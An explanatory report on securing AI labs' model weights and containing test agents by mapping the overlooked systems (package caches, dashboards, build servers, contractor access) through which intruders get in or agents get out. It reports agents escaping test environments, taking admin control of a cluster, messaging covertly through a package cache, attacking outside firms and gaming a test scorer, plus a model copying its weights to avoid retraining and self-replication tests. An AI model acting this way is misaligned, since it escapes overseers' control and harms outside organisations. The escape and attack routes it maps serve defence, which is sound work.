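# Protecting AI model weights and containing AI agents when overlooked systems are the way in or out

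## Model weights, agents and the systems around them

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, must stop other people from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They must also contain their own agents, AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, while they test what those agents can do. Labs guard the weights closely, but hundreds of lesser systems surround them, including package caches, dashboards, cameras, cooling controls and contractors' accounts. Few of these systems hold anything worth stealing, but an intruder can use one to reach something valuable, and an agent can use one to reach the open internet. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 through a server for software packages.

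### Weights and their copies

A neural network computes its output by doing arithmetic on the input and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months until the outputs are good. The trained weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

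Nearly everything a developer pays for ends up in the model's weights. *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, a US policy research organisation. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, before counting talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. These prices are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is what makes the weights worth stealing. A thief also needs some expertise and perhaps details of the model's design, which Nevo considered minor obstacles.

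A copy also comes without the lab's controls. The lab can watch for abuse and close accounts when customers use a model through its own service, but not when someone runs a copy on private hardware. Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

A lab has to keep copies of its model weights in several places in order to use them. Training clusters regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Storage systems keep those checkpoints and the finished versions. Inference servers, the machines that answer requests, load the weights into memory. Researchers also keep their own checkpoints for experiments, and these are probably the easiest to lose track of. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, the company had locked down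 the weights of the model family involved by July 23, but six days later it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. It then put the checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

Every person with permission to read the files also adds some risk. Nevo asked listeners to imagine 50 employees, each of whom the chief executive is 98% sure would never leak the weights. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 64%, even though most companies would call this staff highly trusted.

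OpenAI could lock its checkpoints away because they were on machines it controlled. A lab can cancel a stolen password, but it can't disable stolen weights, because they can be run without the developer's permission. The thief can also make more copies before anyone notices the first. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, and they have circulated ever since.

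### Peripheral systems and the routes through them

A peripheral system is one that holds no weights and gets little security attention, but is connected to systems that matter more. Four kinds matter here. Build and package systems turn source code into running software and supply the outside components it needs. A package cache, for instance, fetches and stores software packages so that other machines don't need to go online for them. Monitoring and business software includes dashboards, log collectors, ticketing tools and chat. Building equipment means cameras, door controllers, and cooling and power controls, which often belong to a facilities team that has little contact with the security team. The last kind, contractor or vendor access, consists of the accounts and network links that outside firms use to do their work.

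Security is often neglected even in systems close to the models. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure" compared with other software, partly because everyone was in a rush and partly because the tools depend on so many others. The documentation for some widely used components warned against running them in a secure environment.

An attacker can use a system that is worthless in itself to reach a valuable one. Suppose a burglar cannot open the door of a fifth-floor flat. The cellar has a broken latch and holds only bicycles, apart from the spare keys that the caretaker hangs there. The burglar can walk into the cellar, take the key to the flat and go upstairs.

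In lateral movement, an attacker goes from one compromised system to others inside the same organisation, like a burglar who breaks into a cellar, finds the keys to a flat upstairs and uses them to get in. Transitive access is the arrangement that makes this possible. Anyone who can reach the cellar can also reach the flat, because the keys are kept there, even though nobody agreed to give them that access. A stronger lock on the flat would not help if its keys were still in the cellar. In a lab, the keys are credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system. Transitive access exists in the layout of the network before an intrusion begins, so defenders can look for it in advance.

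The intermediate system may belong to another company. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes an attack on a cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for business customers. The intruders went through the provider to Fireworks' development machines and took internal data, billing records and datasets. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI concluded that this restriction was insufficient when the machines could reach shared services that offered "transitive paths" out. A full list of who can reach the weights therefore includes the people and programs with permission to read them, anyone who can take over those people's accounts or those programs, anyone who can take over the accounts or programs of that second group, and so on.

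### Four outcomes that news reports merge

Booth wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (TIME, 2026) that OpenAI's models "broke containment". The phrase fairly describes what the agents did, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model itself left OpenAI's systems, and no public evidence shows that it did. Words like "escape", "breach" and "theft" cover four quite different events.

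| Outcome | What leaves the lab | What it requires | What the lab can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by people | A copy of the weights | Read access to the files, a way to move them out, hardware to run them | Nothing that affects the copy |
| Unauthorised use of a model | The model's answers | A working account or credential | Revoke the access |
| Escape by an agent | The agent's actions, while the weights stay put | A route from the test environment to other systems | Stop running the model |
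| Self-exfiltration | A copy of the weights, taken by the model itself | All that theft requires, from an agent's starting point | Nothing that affects the copy |

Unauthorised use is common. Criminals steal a company's credentials for an AI service and resell the access, which Google's incident responders call "LLMjacking". Greig reports cases from their work in 2026 in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and, at some organisations, reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. The unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model, discussed later under contractors and vendors, also belongs in this category.

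Theft of weights is less well documented. The LLaMA leak broke the terms of a sharing arrangement and involved no intrusion. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a government that had stolen weights would have no reason to announce it, and the lab might not know. A RAND report identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The RAND report also sets out the scale of five security levels that the next section explains.

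Agents have escaped at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the US Institute for Security and Technology, describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Six runs, in three incidents, had reached the open internet from a test partner's environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so these agents did not have to break anything to get out.

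The same analysis covers a third case that looks similar but was not an escape. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its own cyber tests, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had permitted internet access, so a tighter network boundary of the kind OpenAI lacked would not have been the remedy.

Self-exfiltration has happened in staged tests. In a 2025 test described by the newsletter Platformer, Anthropic led Claude Opus 4 to believe that a hostile party was about to retrain it, and the model tried to copy its own weights to safety. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a more demanding test, in which models had to break into vulnerable machines and set up a running copy of a model there. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model, copied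 its own weights in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were copying Qwen's weights, not their own.

Self-exfiltration requires an agent to reach its own weights and then get a copy running on someone else's machine. The experiment provides a lot of evidence about the second step but very little about the first, because anyone can download Qwen's weights. Reaching weights that a lab is guarding is probably the harder step. An agent is usually spread over several machines. An inference server holds the weights and produces text, another program passes that text along as commands, and a separate machine inside the test environment carries them out. An agent that breaks out of this last machine can move onto the network, but it would still need to reach the weights on the inference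 server.

As of early December 2026, no model is confirmed to have gone that far outside a staged test, but the public record does not fully settle the question. OpenAI described no copying of weights in its account of the July incident. It did report that by July 19 agents had administrator control of a computing cluster inside the company and had obtained tokens for the service that stores its cloud credentials. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the only outside investigation of the agents' behaviour, and it covers events only up to July 13. Platformer relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the public evidence is consistent with agents having later copied their own weights out, or having set up lasting unauthorised copies on OpenAI's own servers.

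Consistency with the evidence is only weak support for the idea that the weights left, and there is a decent reason to doubt that they did. METR found that the agents were focused on tricking the automated scorer of their test, and a copy of their weights would not have helped with that. Still, nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked. A defender who only watches for weights leaving would also miss Patel's other possibility, copies running without permission on the lab's own machines.

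### People and agents as intruders

A package cache answers requests from any machine with the right credential, whether a criminal, an employee or an agent sent them, so one neglected system can serve all three. An outside thief can use the cache to get closer to the weights, and an agent in a test environment can use it to get out, since it may be the only system within reach that is connected to the internet. The techniques overlap too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written by security practitioners who were sceptical of OpenAI's first account, called the methods in the July incident mundane. Exposed credentials and zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet, are familiar from human intrusions, but the practitioners had not seen an agent put together the whole attack chain unsupervised before.

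A human outsider first has to get in, by deceiving an employee or finding a flaw in an internet-facing system, and much of ordinary security is meant to prevent that. An agent starts inside, because the lab has to give it a machine and credentials for it to do its work. OpenAI had issued its agents a shared credential for the package cache. METR notes that the agents could exchange messages through the cache using only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The closest human comparison is a malicious employee, although a lab can interview an employee and check references.

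The other difference is scale. In the SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, attackers used a software update to plant hidden access in 18,000 organisations, but went further in only about 200. Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that a person steered each of those 200 intrusions by hand, so the attackers' time limited how much they could do. OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a shared channel, and METR estimates that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

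The arithmetic of the 50 employees also applies here. If a weakness is so obscure that only one run in a thousand would find it, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent runs finds it is about 70%. The actual runs were not independent, because an agent that found something could tell the others, which makes matters worse for the defender. Least privilege, the rule of giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs, therefore has to account for how many agents will hold the same permission at the same time.

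Some of the differences favour the lab. It can record what its agents do, and often the reasoning they write out as they work. METR's investigators had about 1,300 such transcripts, which a human intruder would not leave behind. The lab can also switch its agents off. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model responsible on July 25, which it could do because, as far as anyone has shown, every copy was still on its own machines.

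## Deciding which attackers to resist and which systems to list

A lab cannot guard hundreds of systems as closely as it guards its model weights, so it has to decide which attackers it means to stop and then find out which of its systems those attackers could use. Most of the vocabulary for deciding which attackers to stop comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. Finding the systems those attackers could use starts with listing the lab's systems and what each one can reach.

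### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), by the people, time and money behind them. Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the lower classes can. RAND then defined the five security levels by the class that each should stop, so a lab at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the same five classes.

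| Class | Level that should stop it | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | SL1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
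| OC4 | SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND put insiders and criminal groups in the same category, OC3, because stopping either one takes a similar investment. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a criminal group, but starts with access.

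A lab that worries about states faces a hard choice between preparing for OC4 and preparing for OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but save OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A leading AI lab should probably expect to be the target of an OC4 operation. The budget for each category can mislead because it covers a single operation. A state has already paid for its tools and staff, so one more attack costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

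The experts agreed about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and it offered the levels as a rough guide, not as a standard that a lab could pass. The later section on judging whether a lab is protected discusses how far labs have progressed since then.

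RAND wrote the classes for people, and a misbehaving agent doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The nearest match is an insider in OC3. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, because they are insiders, hold zero-days or have spent more time studying the system than its developers did. This fairly describes tens of thousands of agents working inside a lab's test environment. SL2 doesn't consider insiders, so SL3 is probably the lowest level that offers much protection against a lab's own agents.

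### Which attacks go through peripheral systems

RAND sorted its 38 ways of attacking weights into nine categories: running unauthorised code; misusing existing credentials; breaking the access control system; bypassing it; attacks specific to AI; unusual access to data or networks, such as reaching a network that has no internet link; physical intrusion; supply chain attacks; and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. A lab that ignored its peripheral systems would be exposed to attacks in at least five of these categories.

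Supply chain attacks are the clearest case. RAND's list of services and equipment an attacker might corrupt includes build tools, monitoring software, chat, video-conferencing, printers and the electric wiring in the walls. The category also covers outside code the lab uses in its own programs and vendors who can see the lab's data.

Attackers can bypass the access control system through a misconfigured machine, a less protected copy of the data or a neglected login method. Uber, for instance, kept backups of databases containing user data in a separate environment that was less secure than its live service, and attackers accessed them there.

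Attackers often get the credentials they misuse from unimportant systems. In the attack on the Sands casino company, the intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's credentials there and used them to compromise the rest of the network. The breach of LastPass, a password manager company, went through an employee's personal computer, which a list of company-owned machines would have missed. The computer's media software had a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years. The intruders captured the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material.

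The other two categories are running unauthorised code and physical intrusion. Attackers often run their code by exploiting known flaws in software that nobody has updated, and overlooked systems tend to be updated late. Physical security depends on cameras, alarms and digital locks, which are computers with flaws of their own.

RAND's experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker, and they counted an attack as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Taking over a random company device with no useful permissions did not count unless the attacker could go on from there. A peripheral system is therefore dangerous mostly because of its links to other systems, and a lab can often remove a link more easily than it can secure the system.

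Only eight of the 38 vectors were probably feasible for states but beyond OC3 attackers, so most of the list is open to a well-funded criminal group. RAND also warned that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A thief can take a poorly protected copy of the weights even if the lab's security is otherwise thorough.

### What each level requires of peripheral systems

At SL1, a lab follows ordinary good practice. It installs software updates within about two weeks, checks the reputation of important software before adopting it, and gives people access according to a few broad roles. Almost nothing at this level is specific to peripheral systems.

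At SL2, the security team aims to overlook nothing. It tracks which people, devices, services and programs have access to which resources, and removes access they no longer need. It can see every device on the network and reviews the security of every new vendor. It also regularly searches the network for stray copies of the weights, unless it has a way to prevent them. These searches matter because a lockdown can miss a copy, as when OpenAI found one more checkpoint six days after locking down the rest.

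RAND first names everyday equipment at SL3. Every device, including printers, keyboards and thermostats, must meet the security policy before it can join the network, and no device may hold a credential it doesn't need for its function. The lab must monitor and secure its whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the lab. Few cooling contractors could meet that standard, so a lab will usually find it easier to remove their access. Machines that store the weights may not also run less secure applications, and no outside service may have access to the weights.

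SL3 is also the first level to require independent security layers. It requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND counts a layer as independent only if it would hold after an attacker had completely defeated all the others, so two layers that accept the same administrator's password count as one.

SL4 and SL5 cut most peripheral systems off from the weights. At SL4, the weights sit in a physically separate setup with a few defined connections, and hardware limits how much data can leave it, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. Only approved programs may run on devices with access. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. At SL5, the weights are either on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built hardware that cannot output them, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated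 network by any means. The later section on separating systems covers how a lab does this.

### Secrets that are harder to fence off than weights

A lab also has secrets that are not in the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

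Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. They took 38 from the earlier framework, some with large changes, and added six, including drawing an insight out of someone in conversation, reading over a researcher's shoulder and learning from former employees. The report also sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. A lab could aim for different levels on the two scales, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

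Weights are large files, and a lab can insist that they stay on a few servers. SL2 already bans them from laptops, which rules out whole groups of attacks. Insights, by contrast, are spread across code on developers' machines, design documents, chat and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was short enough that it could have leaked through one overheard phone call.

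This changes which systems count as peripheral. An attacker might pass through the chat server on the way to the weights, but the server itself holds insights, as do the document store, the video-conferencing system and a camera pointed at a whiteboard. AI tools add a newer route, since a coding assistant with broad access to the lab's code may show restricted material to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

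The main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the secrets so that no person or system holds all of them. At ISL2, labs do this informally by telling only the teams that need to know. At ISL3, they formally divide the secrets into named compartments. ISL4 adds encryption between compartments. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, and researchers could also face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be very burdensome, but disagreed about whether any particular secret justifies them. ISL3 seems like a more realistic aim for most labs.

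A stolen insight, such as a training method, is also useful in a different way from stolen weights. A thief can run a model from its weights at once, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a training method. The method can then be applied to every later model. For example, someone who had learned early how to train models on people's ratings of their answers would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

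### Whether stolen weights still matter

A serious objection to spending this much on weights is that a rival can benefit from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which anyone with an account can collect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025, public reports suggested that its V3 and R1 models could compete with leading American ones on several benchmarks, although DeepSeek had trained them with roughly a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to better algorithms and techniques, including distillation.

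A stolen model also loses its lead over time as other developers release better models whose weights anyone can download. If these open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a thief who steals a leading closed model today gets its capabilities only a few months early.

The objection weakens one argument for protecting weights. In 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that stealing a model might give an attacker years of advantage in a race between countries. If open models are only months behind, that estimate is too high for most attackers. But Nevo's main worry was that a model could help someone do something terrible, and that danger is little changed if its developer has a better model a few months later.

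For dangerous abilities, a few months can matter a great deal. If only the developer and its approved customers have a model that is very good at finding software flaws, then even half a year gives defenders time to find and fix those flaws first. A theft would end that head start immediately. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain models permanently. Security for the weights is probably best understood in the same way.

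A thief could also gain more than the gap between public models suggests, because they could take a model the lab has not yet released. Distillation produces an imitation, which takes further training and may lack some of the original's abilities. A developer distilling a model has to collect its outputs through the lab's own service, where the lab can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, so a lab that follows its framework is supposed to defend against distillation too.

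The objection has little bearing on agents, because an agent that escapes its test environment can damage other people's systems whether or not its weights are worth stealing. A lab that stopped worrying about theft would still need to know which of its machines an agent could use to reach the internet.

Still, the objection can help a lab decide which models to protect most. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. By the same reasoning, a lab can relax the protection of an old model once open models have all its dangerous capabilities, and shift the effort to newer checkpoints.

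### Making the list and tracing the paths

The list should cover every system that is connected to anything else, however dull. For each one, the lab records what it is, who owns it, who can change it, and what it can log in to or deploy software to. A separate checklist from RAND calls for a central inventory of the models in production, which shows where those copies of the weights are. The lab needs to add its research checkpoints and backups to that inventory.

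Purchase records, cloud bills, login records, facilities contracts and the network's own record of connected devices will each contain something the others lack, so it helps to compare them. If a device is on the network but in none of the other records, the first step is to assign it an owner.

People most often get the entry for who can change a system wrong, because they list who uses it instead. Someone who can change a dashboard's software, rather than only read the dashboard, can make it do anything it has permission to do, including logging in to other systems. The entry therefore has to include any outside firms, automatic update programs and agents that can make changes. For example, SolarWinds could change software at 18,000 organisations through its updates, but few of them would have listed it.

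The lab can then draw the list as a map, with an arrow from one system to another wherever control of the first gives access to the second. At this stage it is safest to assume that any login gives full control, unless someone has tested the restriction meant to prevent it. The lab finds an intruder's routes by working backwards from each copy of the weights. It marks every system with an arrow to that copy, then every system with an arrow to one of those, and continues until it finds no new systems. It finds an agent's routes by following the arrows forwards from the test environment and checking whether they lead to the internet or the weights.

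Finally, the lab ranks the links by how many paths would disappear if each were removed and how much work would stop. It first removes links that are on many paths but support little useful work. The lab has to recount after each removal, because removing one link can change how many paths depend on the others.

### A worked example

The seven systems below are invented. An outsider can reach the contractor portal from the internet, and agents start in the test environment.

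| System | Owner | Who can change it | What it can log in to or deploy to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor portal | Purchasing | An outside firm | Cooling controls, dashboard |
| Cooling controls | Facilities | Facilities staff, the outside firm | Dashboard |
| Dashboard | Nobody on record | Anyone in operations | Build server |
| Test environment | Research | Researchers, agents | Dashboard, file relay |
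| Build server | Engineering | Engineers | Weight store, file relay |
| File relay | IT | IT staff | The internet |
| Weight store | Security | Two named people | Nothing |

None of the seven entries looks alarming alone, and only the build server connects directly to the weight store. Tracing the arrows gives five paths that matter:

- contractor portal → dashboard → build server → weight store
- contractor portal → cooling controls → dashboard → build server → weight store
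- test environment → dashboard → build server → weight store
- test environment → dashboard → build server → file relay → internet
- test environment → file relay → internet

The map has nine links in all. Their counts are very uneven:

| Link | Paths that disappear without it |
|---|---|
| Dashboard to build server | 4 of 5 |
| Build server to weight store | 3 of 5 |
| Test environment to dashboard | 2 of 5 |
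| File relay to internet | 2 of 5 |
| Each of the other five links | 1 of 5 |

Removing the dashboard's login to the build server is the best single change, because it closes four of the five paths. It is also probably easy, since the dashboard only has to show what the build server is doing, and the build server can send it that information without accepting a login from it. Nobody had a reason to notice this login earlier, because the dashboard has no owner and the engineers who own the build server would think of the dashboard as only a screen.

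The one remaining path is the shortest, from the test environment through the file relay to the internet. OpenAI's agents took a similar route through the package cache. The number of paths doesn't reflect how easy each one is, and a path with two links is usually easier than one with four. If the lab had stopped after its best cut, it would have protected the weights but left its agents a way out. Cutting the test environment's access to the file relay closes this path too, while the relay still serves everyone else.

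Cutting two other links, from the build server to the weight store and from the file relay to the internet, would also remove all five paths. But the build server may need to deploy software to the weight store, and a file relay with no outside connection has no purpose. So the lab has to consider what each cut would disrupt as well as how many paths it would remove.

A real map has thousands of links, so software has to do the counting. People still have to check the entries, because one login missing from the table would have hidden the most important link here.

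### Why the number of connected systems matters

A simple sum shows how much a lab can gain by disconnecting systems. Suppose that *n* systems have some path to the weights, and that each has a chance *p* of being compromised in a given year. If the systems are independent, the sum works as it did for the 50 trusted employees, and the chance that an attacker compromises at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

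The values below are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

| Connected systems | Yearly chance for each | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.5% | about 10% |
| 20 | 0.25% | about 5% |

A system with a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise would be compromised about once every 200 years on average. A lab with 200 such systems should still expect about one compromise a year, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Halving each system's yearly chance of compromise would reduce this to 39%, while disconnecting 180 of the systems would reduce it to about 10%, even if the remaining 20 were no safer than before.

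That comparison overstates the advantage of disconnection a little, because it sets a tenfold cut in the number of systems against only a halving of the risk of each. When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, so a tenfold cut in either would help about equally. But a lab can often disconnect nine systems out of ten, because most of them never needed the connection. Making 200 cameras, printers and dashboards ten times harder to break into is a much bigger job, and some of it depends on their manufacturers. The main theme of RAND's SL3 is likewise to aggressively reduce what an attacker can reach.

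The 63% is the chance that an attacker gets into at least one connected system. The chance that the weights are stolen is lower, because the attacker has to get through the remaining links on the path. *p* also depends on who is attacking. If 0.5% were right for an OC2 attacker picking easy targets, it would be far too low for an OC4 team that spends a year on one lab.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the systems fail independently. If all 200 are the same model of camera with the same undiscovered flaw, then in the extreme case they all fail together or not at all. The chance that any of them fails is then only 0.5%, but if one does, the attacker gets all 200.

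Shared credentials break the assumption in a more damaging way, because one compromise then causes others. Suppose the lab has cut its connected systems from 200 to 20, but all 20 accept an administrator's password that is also stored on the 180 it disconnected. An attacker who gets into any of the 200 can find that password. If the password works from anywhere on the lab's network, the yearly chance is back at 63%, although only 20 systems on the map have a path to the weights. The lab therefore has to record where each credential is stored as well as where it works, and draw an arrow from every system that holds a copy to every system that accepts it.

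## Securing build and package systems

The dashboard in the worked example was dangerous because it could log in to the build server. Build servers need more protection than most peripheral systems because a lab's other machines run whatever software they produce. Attackers have exploited that trust for years, and two such attacks reached OpenAI in the spring of 2026.

### From a programmer's change to running software

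A programmer saves a change to a shared code repository, which keeps every version and records who changed what. At many companies, a second programmer reads the change first. The new version then triggers an automated build, in which a build server or a hosted service such as CircleCI or GitHub Actions fetches the code and follows a list of instructions to produce a finished program.

Most programs also need packages that outsiders wrote. The build server downloads these from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and each package may need others. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), reports that Log4j, a logging package with a severe flaw, was as many as twelve layers down in some programs. Finally, a deployment system copies the finished program to the machines that will run it.

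People review source code but rarely read the compiled program. Whoever controls the build server can therefore add instructions after the last review, and every machine that accepts the program will run them with that machine's permissions. Suppose a build server holds no passwords and cannot reach the weight store, but builds the software for the inference servers. Those servers load the weights into memory, so an intruder who alters their software can access the weights without logging in to the servers. The lab's map of access paths therefore needs an arrow from the build server to every machine that runs its output.

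In practice most build servers hold secrets as well, because they need credentials to fetch private code, sign the finished program and deploy it.

### Four breaches from 2020 to 2024

SolarWinds makes Orion, a network monitoring program that many US government agencies used. Intruders from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service were in the company's network from as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds never established how they got in. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates their test run to October 2019 and the first malicious release to February 20, 2020. The intruders changed the program during the build, without altering the source code repository. They removed their code in June. The security firm FireEye detected an intruder in its own network in November, according to GAO,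 and SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12. SolarWinds had earlier investigated one customer's suspicious incident with two outside security companies but had not found the cause.

The figure of 18,000 affected organisations is based on downloads of the update. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers, compared with the 200 or so that Nevo mentioned. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of network data and had an interest in a low number, though it said the figure was consistent with government estimates. Some customers had never installed the update. Others had put it on a server with no internet access, where the malicious code couldn't contact its operators, so a limit on outbound traffic protected them from an attack that hadn't yet been discovered. SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, with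 separate credentials, and comparing the builds.

Codecov's customers ran its script during their builds to measure how much of their code the tests covered. An attacker found a storage key in a software image Codecov had published and used it to replace the script with one that collected secrets from the customers' builds. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, dates the first change to January 31, 2021 and the discovery to April 1. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), a customer discovered the change by comparing the script's checksum, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, with the one on GitHub. Codecov had always offered this check but had never documented it properly. The attacker used the altered script to reach some source code at Rapid7, a security company,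 as Security Magazine reported. Codecov revoked the key, replaced its other production keys, set up alerts for any change to the script and began moving customers to a signed program.

CircleCI ran builds for other companies and stored the credentials those builds needed. On December 16, 2022, an intruder compromised an engineer's laptop with malware that the antivirus software missed. CircleCI found that the intruder had taken over a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication, and that the engineer could create access tokens for production systems. By December 22 the intruder had copied customers' encrypted keys and tokens and obtained the encryption keys. A customer reported suspicious activity on December 29, and CircleCI knew the scope of the intrusion by January 4. It limited production access to a small group of staff, added further login checks and told every customer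 to replace every stored secret. When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported misuse.

The last case involves XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, describes how someone using the name Jia Tan worked diligently on the project for over two years, became a maintainer and then installed a backdoor that affected remote login on several popular versions of Linux. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found it in March 2024, about five weeks after the first altered release. According to The Intercept (2024), he was trying to speed up his computer when he noticed a program using more processing power than he expected. The altered releases were withdrawn before most stable versions of Linux had adopted them. If the backdoor had run a little more efficiently, it might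 well have reached those versions too.

### The package attacks of 2026

On March 31, 2026, attackers who had taken over a lead maintainer's account published two malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. The versions were available for only a few hours, SecurityWeek reported, but an automated build at OpenAI downloaded and ran one. That build had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that ChatGPT and other desktop apps come from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the attackers probably didn't get the certificate because of the order and timing of the build's steps. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and gave users until May 8 to update their apps. It traced the problem to a build configuration that used a movable version label and set no minimum age for new packages.

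Six weeks later, a group called TeamPCP distributed 84 malicious packages tied to TanStack, another set of JavaScript tools (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*). The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* describes how the group's code took over TanStack's own release build, which then published the packages without the group having stolen a publishing password. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a small number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had altered the company's software or reached its production systems, but OpenAI had to replace its app certificates again.

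Other victims were still finding damage months later. In September, the security company CrowdSec disclosed that someone had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories through a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories*, 2026).

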